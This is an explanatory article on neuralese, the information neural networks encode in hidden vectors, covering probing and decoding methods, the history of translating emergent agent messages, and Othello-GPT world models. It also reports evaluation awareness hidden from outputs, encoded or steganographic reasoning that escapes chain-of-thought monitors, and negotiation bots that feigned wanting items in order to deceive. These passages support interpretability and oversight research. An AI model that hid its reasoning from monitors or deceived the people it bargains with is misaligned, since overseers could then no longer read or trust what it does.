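# Neuralese: The Internal Representations of Neural Networks and the Difficulty of Decoding Them

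## What a network's hidden vectors are and why they are not in words

Neuralese is information that a neural network encodes in its own lists of numbers rather than in a human language. A language model takes in text and puts out text, but everything in between is arithmetic on these lists, and ordinary training does not make them readable to people. Researchers want to read them because a model can compute things that never appear in its output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs inside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that the model was treating a conversation as a test when its written output did not mention this. A decoder is any method that turns the numbers into something a person can read. Checking whether a decoder's readings are true is often much harder than building it.

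### One sentence through a transformer

Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and must predict what comes next. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A lookup table contains a vector for each token, which is an ordered list of numbers. The model therefore starts with five vectors, one for each position in the text. In a large model, each vector holds several thousand numbers.

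These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any position is a running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream, a view of transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An activation is the vector at a particular layer and position while the network processes a particular input.

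The right continuation of "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", because the subject is "keys". But the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, which began as the vector for "cabinet", a singular noun. Some information about the plural therefore has to move from the second position to the fifth as the vectors pass through the layers. The model carries this information as numbers rather than as the word "plural".

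Only the last step turns the model's vectors back into words. For each token in the vocabulary, the model has a list of output weights. It multiplies the final vector by that list, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for the token. A standard formula turns the 100,000 scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws a token from them and adds it to the text, and the whole run (a forward pass) starts over. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2025, points out that this last step throws away almost all the information in the final vector.

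A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. Information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, and it can get back from a late layer to an early one only through a token that the model has written. This limit is why language models use a chain of thought, the reasoning they write as text before an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as working memory, because a transformer can solve a hard enough problem only by writing down intermediate results.

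A model's text can carry far less information than its hidden vectors can. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development published in April 2025, gives the arithmetic. One token chosen from 100,000 carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as a single number in the format that models commonly use. The residual stream has thousands of such numbers at every position. The vectors may hold less than this upper limit, but the difference in capacity explains why people who read every word of a model's reasoning may still miss most of what the model computed.

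### Training works on the output

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and activations. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to lower the training loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0. The activations affect the loss only through the probabilities they produce, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every text have the same loss, even if one stores its information in an orderly way and the other in a way that looks random.

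Later stages of training do not change this. Developers reward reasoning models for reaching correct answers, and Korbak and colleagues observe that this shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes activations, according only to whether it helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer. They attribute the mostly readable English in the chain of thought to the model's earlier training on human text, which leaves a strong tendency to use words as people do. Activations have no such tendency because they were never trained to match human writing.

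The information also need not sit in any one place. A network could mark the plural by raising the third number in the vector, or by shifting all the numbers slightly in a particular pattern. In the second case, the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of all possible activations, and no single number reveals much about it. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) estimates that a concept stored along a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each of the d numbers. With 1,280 numbers, as in the model they studied, that is less than 3%. Each number therefore combines small contributions from many concepts. A network may even store more concepts than the vector has numbers, which researchers call superposition.

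*Reflections on Neuralese* notes that the vectors for the tokens in a network's vocabulary are spread very thinly through the space. Most of the points the network can reach are not near any of them. A useful intermediate result may have no short wording in English.

### The same function in different numbers

Even if a concept were represented by a single entry of the vector, the number in that entry could still be arbitrary. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and an output is computed from it with the weights (1, 2). The result is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.

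Suppose the activation and the weights are arrows on a sheet of paper, and both are rotated by 45 degrees about the origin. The activation becomes about (1.41, 2.83) and the weights become about (−0.71, 2.12). Since 1.41 × (−0.71) is about −1 and 2.83 × 2.12 is about 6, the weighted sum is still 5. The output stays the same even though every entry has changed, because the sum depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, and a rotation preserves both. A person who had decided that the first entry stood for "plural", because it was large for plural sentences, would find no such entry in the rotated version, though both versions compute the same thing.

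The same trick works on a whole transformer, because its parts use weighted sums both to read from the residual stream and to add their results back. *ARO* (2026) states the rule, which is to rotate the stream and multiply the rotation into every weight matrix that takes the stream as input or adds to it. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the result for each part of a transformer block, provided that the normalisation step, which rescales each vector to a standard length, treats all entries alike.

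Elhage and colleagues tested this on a real model with 200 million weights. They first replaced its normalisation step with one that meets this condition, then rotated the model at random. Its loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts. They also trained a model in which every layer read and wrote through its own random rotation, and it learned as well as an ordinary one.

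The task doesn't require the particular axes a model ends up with, but in practice they are not quite arbitrary. Tim Dettmers had found that a few entries in the residual stream of large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, always in the same positions. If the axes were arbitrary, a large value should be spread over many entries. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the effect in their own model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such entries out of 1,280. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They still suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the adjustment to each weight by that weight's own history and so depends on the choice of axes.

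Later work supports the suspicion, at least partly. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if one rotates the weights, trains, and rotates back, plain gradient descent, which adjusts all weights by one common rule, gives the same model as before, whereas Adam gives a different one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the difference on a small matrix-fitting problem. A rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left the gradient descent solution the same to fifteen decimal places. On average, though, the rotation made Adam's solutions neither better nor worse, so the experiment showed that Adam's solution depends on the axes but gave no sign that this dependence is meaningful. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds that separate scaling factors for each entry in the normalisation step can also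 single out particular axes, as can output weights that the developer holds fixed.

A decoder built for one network may not work on another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared small transformers of the same design that had started from different random weights. Its hypothesis is that such copies compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, so a direction found in one copy is generally meaningless in another until the rotation between them is known. A single batch of activations is enough to find the rotation, but this requires running both networks on the same text, and there is no universal codebook to use instead.

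### Neurons are different

The freedom to rotate ends inside the MLP, where the network computes many weighted sums of the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line, to each sum separately. Each sum corresponds to one neuron, whose value is the function's output.

The simplest nonlinear function in common use sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. It turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), and the weights (1, 2) then give 3. If (3, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (2.83, 1.41), which has no negative entries, so the function leaves it unchanged. The rotated weights then give 1 instead of 3, so this time the rotation has changed the answer. A network's neurons can therefore be reordered freely, but blending them makes it a different network. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) calls axes that matter in this way a privileged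 basis, which is the usual term.

Neurons are privileged but not necessarily legible, and for years most researchers thought they were illegible. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026 opinion began to shift. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's computation in terms of neurons takes no more units than explaining it in terms of directions learned by a second network. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. The essay acknowledges that this figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for ignoring weak values. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the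 Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, showed that removing the weakest 92% of one model's neuron values on each pass raised its loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear function, a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow. The neurons also still write their results into the residual stream, which most decoders read and whose axes are close to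 arbitrary.

### What people mean by "neuralese"

The word "neuralese" predates the present worry about it. Andreas, Dragan and Klein proposed it in *Translating Neuralese* (2017) for the "artificial language" of vectors that pairs of artificial agents learned to send each other to cooperate. In one game, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. Nobody could tell from the messages alone whether the agents were reporting their coordinates at every moment or only announcing when they entered and left. Andreas, Dragan and Klein built a translator that matched messages by the beliefs each would produce in a listener.

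By early 2025, "neuralese" had come to refer to messages a network sends to itself, rather than messages between networks. *AI 2027* did much to spread this use. It describes a fictional company that makes a breakthrough in "neuralese recurrence and memory". The company's model passes its residual stream back to its own early layers, so it can reason at length without writing anything down, and its long-term memory is also stored as a bundle of vectors. *AI 2027* knew of no leading company that had yet done this in its best models. It suggested that the gain was probably too small to justify slower training, and forecast that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027.

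*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a research agenda, uses neuralese only in the narrow sense of feeding activations directly back into earlier layers. It separates this from "encoded reasoning", in which the model writes text that doesn't show people what it is working out. The writing may drift into a private dialect, hide a second message in its choice of synonyms, or rely on concepts that no reader has. The distinction matters for the remedy because encoded reasoning leaves a transcript to study, while a loop of vectors leaves nothing in words. Linch's *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (2026) also reserves the term for the loop.

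That post appeared in September 2026, just after the news outlet The Information reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reuses some of its layers in a loop. The report brought the term to a wide public, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, and its meaning loosened again. According to Baronchelli (2026) in *Neuralese in plain English*, a Microsoft report from December 2026 uses the term for any AI reasoning or communication that people cannot see or understand. The press has meanwhile returned to something like the 2017 meaning. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) describes agents that talk to each other in a language of their own.

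For the problem of decoding, the most useful definition of neuralese is information that a network encodes in its own vectors rather than in human language, whether it stays inside one forward pass, goes back into the same network or travels to another one. This definition is broader than the one limited to the loop and narrower than Microsoft's. Langtree (2026) defines the word in nearly these terms in *Neuralese Recurrence*. The reason to group the three cases together is that they pose the same difficulty. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that a vector a model feeds back to itself is about as hard to put into English as any other vector from the middle of the network. The loop does make decoding more important, because more of the reasoning happens out of sight.

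### Three questions for any decoder

For the sentence about the keys, a researcher might collect activations from many sentences at the position just before the verb and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences whose answer is independently known, the activations carry that information, but the network may not have worked it out itself. An activation also holds much of the input text, so a powerful enough probe could recover the word "keys" and determine on its own that it is plural. The score would then reflect what the probe had learned about grammar rather than anything the network had done.

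To test whether the network uses this information, the researcher changes the activation so that the probe now gives "singular", lets the network continue, and checks whether "is" overtakes "are". If the prediction doesn't change, the network may not have been using the information, or it may have had a second copy elsewhere. The inputs that activate a unit can also be a poor guide to what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John.

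A network may hold and use information in categories that don't match those of English. Andreas and colleagues raised this at the start, noting that even an agent restricted to natural language might choose a different message from the one a person would choose in the same situation. The *Roadmap* agenda compares the extreme case to a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics, who recognises the words but can't understand what they mean together. Milder cases turn up in ordinary models. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A decoder that has to answer in English will produce some phrase for such a neuron, and the phrase may be right on nearly every example anyone checks. Catching the error requires testing cases where similar labels give different predictions. For a neuron labelled "the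 letters iy", one such case is a sentence that contains "do it yourself" but not "iy".

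## Translating the messages of game-playing agents

The term "neuralese" was first used for messages sent by agents playing simple games. The simplicity of the games made these messages easier to study than most of what a network computes. Andreas and colleagues always knew what an agent had observed when it sent a message, but they needed a translation to learn which part of the observation the message conveyed.

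### The agents and their games

Each agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from one time step to the next. At every step it took in an observation of the world, its own memory and its partner's latest message. It produced an estimate of the reward each possible action would bring, a new memory and a message of 64 numbers. This message went straight into the partner's network, so training could adjust the weights that produced it according to how the message affected the shared reward.

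In two of the games, both players saw a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs. Only the speaker knew which was the target, and the listener had to pick it. For examples of human messages, Andreas and colleagues used existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. In the third game, the two cars each had to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. The researchers paid pairs of online workers to play this game, told them they were driving in thick fog, and let them send messages of one to three words. The 382 games yielded about 2,000 messages.

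Translation software usually learns from parallel text, the same sentences in two languages. Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so no such text exists for neuralese. One could try to create some by pairing the messages that an agent and a person send in the same situation, but the paired messages might not mean the same thing. In an example from a talk by Andreas and colleagues, the agent reports coordinates where a person might write "in the intersection".

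### Matching beliefs

"Translating Neuralese" defines the meaning of a message as the belief it produces in a listener who knows how the speaker uses it. A vector and an English phrase are good translations of each other if they produce nearly the same belief.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other car is equally likely to be inside or outside the intersection, and that an agent sends a certain vector nine times as often from inside. A listener who receives the vector should then be 90% sure that the car is inside. Suppose also that human drivers write "ok" 60% of the time wherever they are, and write "in the intersection" 20% of the time when inside and 5% of the time when outside. A translator that picks the phrase people use most often in the situations where the vector occurs will choose "ok", which has a 60% share there against about 19% for "in the intersection". But "in the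 intersection" is the better translation, because it raises the listener's belief that the car is inside to 80%, while "ok" leaves it at 50%.

In general, let s be what the speaker observes, c what the listener observes, and z the message. The listener's belief is a probability for each possible s, which follows from Bayes' rule:

β(z, c) = p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) · p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) · p(s′, c)

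The sum in the denominator runs over everything the speaker might have observed. An observation s gets a high probability if it was likely to begin with and a speaker who observed it would often send z.

Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the beliefs that two messages produce. It is the sum, over every possible s, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first probability. The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. In the example, it is about 0.04 for "in the intersection" and 0.37 for "ok".

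A phrase might match the vector in one situation and not in another, so the full criterion is an average:

q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c) ) ]

The average gives most weight to situations where a speaker could plausibly send either message. The best translation of a vector z is the phrase z′ with the lowest q. The same procedure in reverse translates English phrases into vectors.

Computing q exactly would require summing over every pair of observations, so the researchers estimated it by sampling. They drew a situation at random, kept the listener's observation fixed, and drew several other observations the speaker might have made instead. For each of these, they calculated the probability of the vector and the probability of the phrase. They rescaled each set of probabilities to sum to one, which gave two beliefs over a short list of possibilities, and computed the divergence between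 them. They averaged the divergence over many situations, repeated this for every phrase, and chose the phrase with the lowest average.

The probabilities came from two small networks, one that imitated the agents and one that predicted which phrase a person would use for a given observation. Noise in the message channel also helped, because without it each observation (for a given memory) would produce exactly one vector, and any other vector would have a probability of zero. The method also requires a list of the possible situations and their probabilities. A game provides this, but nobody has such a list for language models that exchange vectors.

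### Preserving belief or preserving action

One could instead define the meaning of a message by what it makes the listener do. Andreas and colleagues show with a small example that the two definitions can give opposite translations. One language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The only few-sided shape is large. Of the two many-sided shapes, the hexagon is large and the other is small.

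When the speaker says "hexagon", a translator that aims to preserve the belief should choose "many". This leaves the listener with two candidate shapes, one of them right, but the listener then has to guess which lever to pull. To preserve the action, the translator should choose "few", because it reliably makes the listener pull the correct lever, marked "large", although it also makes the listener certain of the wrong shape.

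Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve belief because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. The resulting translation may lead to worse play, but their Proposition 1 limits how much worse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a translation has a q of at most D, a listener who hears the translation earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than one who shares the speaker's language.

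The proof first converts the KL divergence into a simpler distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality implies that δ is at most √(D/2) on average. Replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ. The listener may therefore underrate the best action by up to δ and overrate a worse one by up to δ, losing at most 2δ in expected reward. The average loss is then at most 2 × √(D/2), which equals √(2D).

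The result assumes that the reward depends only on the two observations and the action, that the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and that the game ends after one message and one action. The last assumption does not hold in the driving game. The guarantee also weakens quickly as translations get worse. For "in the intersection", with a divergence of 0.037, the loss is at most 0.27. For "hexagon" and "many", the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, and the formula gives a bound of 1.18. This is larger than the entire range of the reward, so the proposition guarantees nothing for the example that motivates it.

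A second proposition covers human players who use different strategies. Some drivers might give their absolute position, for instance, and others their position relative to something else. If one group's strategy exactly matches the agents' and no one else uses that group's phrases, the method will translate the agents' messages only into those phrases, however rare they are. This is not guaranteed if no human player has ever used the agents' strategy.

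### How well the translations worked

Andreas and colleagues tested a translation by giving a listener the translated message and two possible situations, and asking which one the speaker had been in. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For translations into English, the listener was a simple statistical model of a person, which agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and for driving. For translations into neuralese, the listener was the agent. The researchers compared belief matching with choosing a message at random and with the pairing method, which picks the message that most often occurs in the same situations.

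| Game | Direction | Random | Pairing | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Neuralese to English | 50% | 72% | 86% |
| Colours | English to neuralese | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Birds | Neuralese to English | 50% | 57% | 75% |
| Birds | English to neuralese | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Driving | Neuralese to English | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| Driving | English to neuralese | 50% | 45% | 61% |

Without translation, pairs of agents scored 100% on colours, 95% on birds and 85% on driving. The simulated listener scored 83%, 77% and 77% with human messages. It did slightly better on colours with the agents' translated messages, scoring 86%. Andreas and colleagues infer that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. This seems plausible, but the simulated listener and the translator had learned from the same human examples, so we can't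 infer from the 86% how well a real person would do with the translations.

The driving results are much weaker, with a score of 57%, which means the translated message barely helped the listener tell two situations apart. The researchers also replayed the moves and messages of human drivers from 100 recorded games while an agent drove the second car and received translations of the human messages. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the pairing method and 1.35 with random translations. Two agents using their own vectors earned 1.93. Players finished 67% of games with either belief matching or pairing, and 64% with random translations.

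### A phrase can fit without being right

The translator chose from a fixed list of messages, which were single words for colours, the 50 most common two-word phrases for birds, and any message that the drivers had sent more than three times. For one bird vector the three best translations were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agents told birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. But large birds with black wings may often have black crowns too, so all three phrases could score well even if the vector conveyed only one of those attributes, or a feature that has no name but correlates with all three.

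*Position: We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that this problem is general, and that if people and machines have different concepts, no existing words will be accurate and researchers should invent new ones for the machines' concepts. In the games, a high q for even the best phrase would at least be some warning that the list contained no good translation. A low q shows only that the phrase and the vector go with the same situations within the game.

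In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) show that the agents' concepts can be far from the obvious ones. They rebuilt an earlier game in which a sender sees two photographs of different kinds of things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sends one of 100 symbols to tell a receiver which is the target. In one version, both agents see the same photographs. In a second version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds, which is meant to force the agents to communicate about kinds of things.

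Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on random noise, which contains no objects. Agents from the first version still picked the right target 95% of the time and agents from the second version 87%, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers swapped the target within a pair of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The agents seem to have compared the two inputs on some low-level property and sent a symbol for the result, so a symbol that often went with photographs of beavers didn't have to mean "beaver".

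The agents' internal vectors fit this explanation. For every pair of images, the researchers measured how similar the sender's two vectors were, then did the same for the receiver and for the original image data. In the first version, the sender's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's but only 0.33 with the image data's. The agents had come to agree on which images were alike, while moving away from the similarities a person would recognise. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the image data but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

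These agents sent discrete symbols rather than vectors, and nobody tried to translate them. The result is still relevant to belief matching, which is based only on situations that come up in the game. In a game with photographs, belief matching could translate a symbol as "beaver", and the two-choice test with further photographs might well confirm it. The noise test reveals the mistake because it uses inputs for which "beaver" and the agents' real rule lead to different predictions. Andreas and colleagues did not run such a test on their bird agents.

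*Neural Babel*, a 2025 UniReps project, used a game in which the correct translation was known in advance, or nearly so. A program selected some of five objects according to one of 72 simple rules, such as "red and circle" or "not purple". A speaker network received the objects and the selection and sent 12 numbers to a listener network, which used them to decide whether a given object had been selected. The pair was right 99.56% of the time. Another network, trained on over a million examples to turn the numbers back into the rule, got the whole rule right in 38% of cases.

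Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The speaker never saw the rule, so if the red objects happened to be exactly the circles, no one could tell from its message whether the program had used "red" or "circle". But counting every rule that selects the right objects raises the score only to 43%. The output was not a valid rule in 39% of cases, and 71% of the valid rules selected the right objects. UniReps attributes the errors mostly to the translator, which picked each of its three words independently. This is probably right in part, though the messages that gave valid rules may have been easier to translate.

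The messages themselves also give reason to doubt that they encode only the rule. On a scale where identical directions score 1, messages for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.91, but messages for different rules had 0.87, because all the messages shared a large common component. With that component removed, the figures were 0.25 and −0.07. If the messages encoded only the rule, the first figure should be close to 1. UniReps suggests that the messages may also have contained facts about the particular set of objects, such as how many the program had selected. The listener could use such facts, but a translator designed to output rules could not express them.

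Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, did without the fixed list of phrases. Their agents described photographs to each other in strings of six symbols. A translation system learned from these strings and a separate set of English photo captions, without being told which caption belonged to which string. Levy and colleagues class the 2017 method as one that needs paired data. This is fair in that Andreas, Dragan and Klein had human messages labelled with the game situations they came from, although nobody had matched a vector to a phrase by meaning.

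The system wrote fluent English and usually got the main objects right. It scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference captions that runs from 0 to 100. That is low, but messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and the same system scored 5.65 on real Chinese captions. It also added details, such as ending one translation with "and a mouse" when the picture contained no mouse. Levy and colleagues suggest that the system had learned how long captions usually are and filled the remaining space. The mouse is an early example of confabulation, a specific claim in a decoder's output that is false or has no basis in what it decodes. A translator that writes freely isn't limited to choosing from a list, but it can substitute what English captions usually contain for the content of the message.

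Each training run also produced its own language. When Levy and colleagues repeated a game from different random starting weights, different images translated well in each run. A dictionary for one pair of agents may therefore not work for another pair, just as the directions inside one transformer may not match those inside another trained separately.

### Negotiating in something like English

Facebook's agents, by contrast, started out in English and drifted away from it. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls, each knowing what the items were worth to themselves but not to the other person. They trained a network to imitate these conversations, then improved it by having it bargain with a copy of itself and rewarding it for good deals.

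When both copies kept learning, their messages stopped being normal English. The reward depended only on the deal, so nothing kept the words in their usual meanings. One message, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, began "Balls have zero to me" and then repeated "to me" seven more times. Mike Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped those runs because it wanted bots that could talk to people. He said there had been no panic, contrary to news reports that alarmed researchers had shut down bots with a secret language.

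To remedy this, Lewis and colleagues kept one copy fixed as an imitator of people, and after every four updates for reward they gave the other copy one update on human conversations. Even then, it predicted human messages slightly less well than before, with a perplexity of 5.86 against 5.47 (roughly, the number of equally likely words it was choosing between). They note that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. They could use this remedy because the messages were made of words, whereas there are no human examples of 64-number vectors to train on.

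Drifted English is still easier to study than vectors, since a reader can see which words recur and guess at the code. To illustrate how such codes could work, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, described an agent that says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. But familiar words can make readers too confident in their guesses. Belief matching could check a guess, because it treats a garbled sentence just as it treats a vector, by identifying which situations lead the speaker to send it.

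The same check would help even when the messages are in good English. Lewis and colleagues found that their bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could concede it later. Someone reading "I want the balls" would form a false belief about the bot's values unless they knew how often the bot sent this message when the balls were worthless to it.

Agents can also exchange messages that mean nothing. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents a similar bargaining task with strings of arbitrary symbols instead of English. When each agent cared only about its own reward, the pair obtained 75% of the best possible joint reward with the symbols as their only channel and 77% with no channel, and their messages consisted mostly of a single symbol. When both agents received the sum of the two rewards,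 the symbols raised the result from 95% to 99%. A message that doesn't depend on what the speaker knows doesn't change a listener's beliefs, so its correct translation is an equally uninformative phrase. If the translator's list contains no such phrase, it will return an informative one anyway.

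## Reading the board inside a network trained on Othello moves

Researchers can check what they decode from a network trained on the board game Othello, because the moves played so far determine the position exactly. If a decoder labels a square as black, anyone can replay the game to see whether it is. Andreas and colleagues had no known correct answers to check their translated messages against.

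In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game. The list of moves doesn't include each disc's current colour, but the next legal moves depend on it.

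### A network that sees only moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each token started with a random vector, so the network received no hint that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board. It had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games.

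After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% after training on championship games and 93.29% before any training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

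In principle, a network could play this well by using a long list of correlations between moves, without representing the board position. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the network's activations represented it.

### How a probe works

A linear probe for one square is a single formula:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation, and W is a table of weights with three rows, one each for black, white and empty. Each row gives the score for its label, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

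Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for every square and layer. They ran the trained network on many games, recorded its activations and labelled each one with the true state of the square. They kept the network fixed and adjusted only W to raise the probability of the correct label. They trained on 80% of the examples and counted the errors on the other 20%.

For comparison, always guessing that a square is empty would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes on a network with random weights were wrong about 27% of the time, since even a random network passes on some information about the moves. On the network trained on random games, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time at the best layer, so training made the board only slightly easier to read.

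Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer. Its error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. The probe was evidently using something that training had put into the activations. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

### Black and white were the wrong labels

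Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion about form in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on the same network, but instead of labelling discs black or white, they labelled them "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if they belonged to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, slightly better than the nonlinear probe.

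A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose the activation stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can then compute only a weighted sum, am + bt + c, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For a black disc, the sum is either a + b + c or −a − b + c, and these two values add up to 2c. For a white disc, it is either a − b + c or −a + b + c, and these also add up to 2c. No choice of weights works, because 2c would have to be both positive and negative.

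A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so it gave the right colours using a step that the network may never have performed. The probe's high accuracy hid the mismatch between the researchers' labels and the network's.

The network's attention also fits the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (units that bring in information from earlier moves) that took information only from every second move, and so only from one player's moves. In hindsight, storing the board this way makes sense because the network can use the same rules for legal moves for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". A probe may fail because the information is missing or because the researcher chose the wrong labels, and the error rate doesn't show which.

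Whether a representation is linear depends on which quantity we say it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

Labelling squares one at a time can also miss structure. With three labels for each of 64 squares, linear probes yield 192 separate directions, and this list doesn't show that "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It turns the activation into a small matrix B and scores each square-label pair by the product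 rᵀBf. This probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many weights as the linear probes, and the 192 directions could be calculated from it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises the board by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than by single cells.

### Editing the board

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal board, Li and colleagues changed that board, for example by turning a white disc on E6 black, and checked which moves the network then predicted.

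They did this by running the training of the nonlinear probe in reverse, keeping the probe's weights fixed and adjusting the activation:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss when the edited board is treated as the correct answer. The derivative points in the direction that increases this loss fastest, so the formula moves the activation in the opposite direction, with the step scaled by α. After several steps, the probe outputs the edited board.

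Editing one layer was often not enough, because the vectors at earlier positions still encoded the real game. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

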